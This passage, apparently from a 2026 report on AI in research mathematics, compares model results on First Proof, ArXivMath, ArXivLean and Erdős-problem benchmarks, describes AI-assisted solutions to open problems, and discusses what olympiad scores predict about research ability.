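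For the second round, in June, Abouzaid and colleagues ran the systems themselves. Each system had 24 hours to work on ten problems without further input. The human proofs were at most eight pages long. The organisers had first tried the problems on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with a 30-minute limit, and none of these models solved any of the final ten.

Thirty experts then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The organisers told referees to count fixing a mathematical gap as a minor revision if they would trust a mathematician in the field to do it and would not need to check the correction.

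Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The best system was ProofCouncil, a scaffold from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University in which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro can call other models. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives its score as six. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives six or seven, because some answers were on the border between minor and major revisions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own solved four or five. Running it on the whole set cost $117, compared with more than $3,000 for ProofCouncil.

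Wei's time estimates would have been a poor guide to which problems the systems could solve. Problem 5, about an equation with random noise, took its three contributors four to five weeks, and one system solved it with a new method that impressed the referees. Problem 4, on stretching four-dimensional boxes, took the mathematician Larry Guth about two weeks at a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it. Two problems are too few to establish a pattern, but Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature.

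Problem 2 shows how much a paper on a closely related problem can help. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to make a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For First Proof, he posed a related question about bands made of flat triangles. He thought that a good graduate student who knew his proof could answer it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Some solutions copied the proof's terminology and even its labels without crediting it.

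ProofCouncil also passed the shareholder problem with a partial answer. It ruled out the large values and proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k with k at least 6. The result for the second family appears to be new, but the system missed what the contributors considered their main idea, the link to the old conjecture.

First Proof (2026) ran a third round in October, with proofs of up to 12 pages. This time wrong answers could receive negative marks, to encourage systems to leave a problem blank. The table combines the scores in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) with the models listed in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

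| System | Models used | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No scaffold | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June, but with ten new problems, a gain of two could easily be luck. The costs are more informative, since GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems in a run that cost $36. A scaffold did not always help, as MerLean solved fewer problems than Astra did alone. Siege left five problems blank and got three of its five submissions right.

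Correct proofs still had gaps in their scholarship. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

### Questions from new papers

Expert grading is too slow and expensive for a monthly test, so Dekoninck and colleagues take research questions from new papers instead. For ArXivMath, a language model reads recent abstracts, discards about 95% of them, and turns results from the remaining papers into questions with a single exact answer. Another pass checks that each question is complete and doesn't reveal the answer, and a person reviews what is left. Each edition takes about $100 of model use and a day of someone's time. In the August 2026 edition, 25 of the 57 questions had been open problems before the paper appeared.

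In ArXivLean, the model receives a theorem from a new paper, already stated in Lean, and has to write a formal proof. One theorem from the June edition is that in 12 dimensions there are infinitely many different ways to arrange 840 spheres around a central sphere of the same size so that they all touch it without overlapping.

| Model | ArXivMath, September | ArXivMath, October | ArXivLean, September |
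|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 90.4% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7% | 83.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 79.8% | 47.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2% | 45.7% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 45.3% | 38.3% | – |

ArXivMath probably makes the models look closer to researchers than they are, because someone has already found the right question and established that it has a neat answer, which a model can guess for full marks. ArXivLean has the opposite bias, because it also tests whether a model can write Lean. But a reviewer removes the theorems that look too hard to formalise, and without that step the models scored close to zero.

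### Open problems

All these tests use questions that a mathematician has already answered, but during 2026 AI systems also solved open problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. On 1 August OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each, but Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

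In October OpenAI released 372 more results, and this time it disclosed how many open problems the model had tried, which was about 4,000 according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI counted 63% of the results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried. Each result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

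Then, on 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until near the end, when Claude pulled ahead.

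These results show that AI can contribute to research mathematics, but they provide less evidence about how often it succeeds or how much help it needs. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao stressed how much is left open by the usual claim that some tools, at some expense and with some supervision, can do some research tasks in some fields. Adamczewski and Bloom summarise his complaints in *FrontierMath Erdős*: companies announce successes but not failures, often leave out the costs and the human guidance, and may not know how much of a solution was already in the literature.

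Adamczewski and Bloom tried to fix most of this with a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose the ones he found hardest and most interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help, for at most $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none.

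An earlier and less selective test had a similar success rate. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 353 open Erdős problems and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine cover seven distinct problems, only four of which were unambiguously settled. Many of the easier Erdős problems had received little attention before the Erdős Problems website made them popular.

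### What an olympiad score predicts

People who took the first gold-medal scores as a sign of wider ability were broadly right, since AI systems were proving research results within about a year. But newer models did that research, with more computing time, tools such as Lean, and in some cases experts who chose the problem and steered the work. The sequence of events therefore doesn't show how much of the later success depended on the ability that the 2025 IMO measured.

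A better check is to compare results for the same model.

| Model | Olympiad result | Research result |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 91.7%, AIME 2025 | 17.6%, MathArena's research tests of autumn 2026 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.5 | 98%, USAMO 2026 | 4 or 5 of 10, First Proof in June (Pro version) |
| Kimi K3 | 35 of 42, IMO 2026 | 0 of 10, First Proof in October (in Humanize) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 of 42, IMO 2026 | 86.7%, ArXivMath in June |
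| Claude Opus 5 | 42 of 42, IMO 2026 | 90.8%, ArXivMath in June |

The research tests differ too much in difficulty for the last column to rank the models. Still, Kimi K3 is a clear case of a model that reached gold level at the IMO and failed at research proofs. First Proof's referees found errors that needed major work in every one of its solutions. They judged the system generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. The scaffold may have caused some of the ten failures, as MerLean's result suggests, but probably not all of them.

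Another problem, seen in the o4-mini row, is that models near the top of an olympiad test can't differ much in score, even when the differences between them matter a great deal in research. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 80.6% on the same research tests, 63 points more than o4-mini, but it could have beaten o4-mini's AIME score by at most 8.3 points.

A low olympiad score may be more informative than a high one. A model that can't prove results in a familiar field, where a short solution is guaranteed, is unlikely to prove them in an unfamiliar one. Newer and larger models tend to do better at everything, so even a strong correlation between olympiad scores and research success across many models wouldn't show that practice on olympiad problems had made a model better at research.

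There is little data for comparing success at olympiads with success at the parts of research that come before and after the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues have no concrete proposal for measuring whether a model can produce interesting conjectures. In a small related test, Dekoninck and colleagues gave four AI agents 48 hours and $500 each to choose a topic and write a post for MathArena's blog. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote technically strong posts, each about a single problem, that a general reader couldn't follow. Only Claude Opus found a relevant topic and new insights, and its post still needed editing.

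Outside mathematics, *Apodex 1.1* (2026) reports results on complete scientific workflows, in which an agent must analyse data and deliver code, figures and a report that agree with one another. GPT-5.6 Sol, which got full marks on the IMO paper, received full credit on 20.6% of these tasks. Like the seven-point threshold in FrontierScience, full credit is demanding, since one inconsistent file can fail an otherwise good analysis.

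### Why MathArena retired its contests, and what remains

Dekoninck and colleagues retired MathArena's contest benchmarks because they were saturated and at risk of contamination. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 AIME, about one wrong answer in 30, so a better model could score almost no higher.

Olympiad scores still distinguish weaker models. On the 2026 IMO paper, the eight models that Cline tested scored from 16 to 42 points, with the smallest open model scoring lowest. For someone choosing a model to run on their own computers, those differences matter more than which company's best model is ahead. Even among models that get full marks, the price of solving a paper can differ severalfold.

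Consistency is also worth measuring after average scores stop being useful. If a model answers each of 30 questions correctly with an independent probability of 97%, it gets a perfect score about 40% of the time. At 99.5%, it gets one about 86% of the time. An evaluator who counts perfect scores over many attempts can therefore tell apart two models whose averages differ by only 2.5 percentage points.

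Developers also need problems with checkable answers for training, and olympiads supply thousands of them. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how to train Nemotron, an open model, to write olympiad proofs. In its first round, the system writes 384 attempts at a problem and accepts a proof outright only if it receives full marks in all 16 automatic gradings. Doubling the attempts from one trained version of the model added little, but a second version solved problems that the first could not. Because the grading is automatic, a research group can run such experiments without hiring referees.

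Researchers are also beginning to train models on material from research papers. Dekoninck and colleagues turned older papers into almost 6,000 questions with checkable answers and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on solutions written by a larger one. Its score rose by only 2.8 points on ArXivMath, but by 10.6 points on telling true research claims from false ones.
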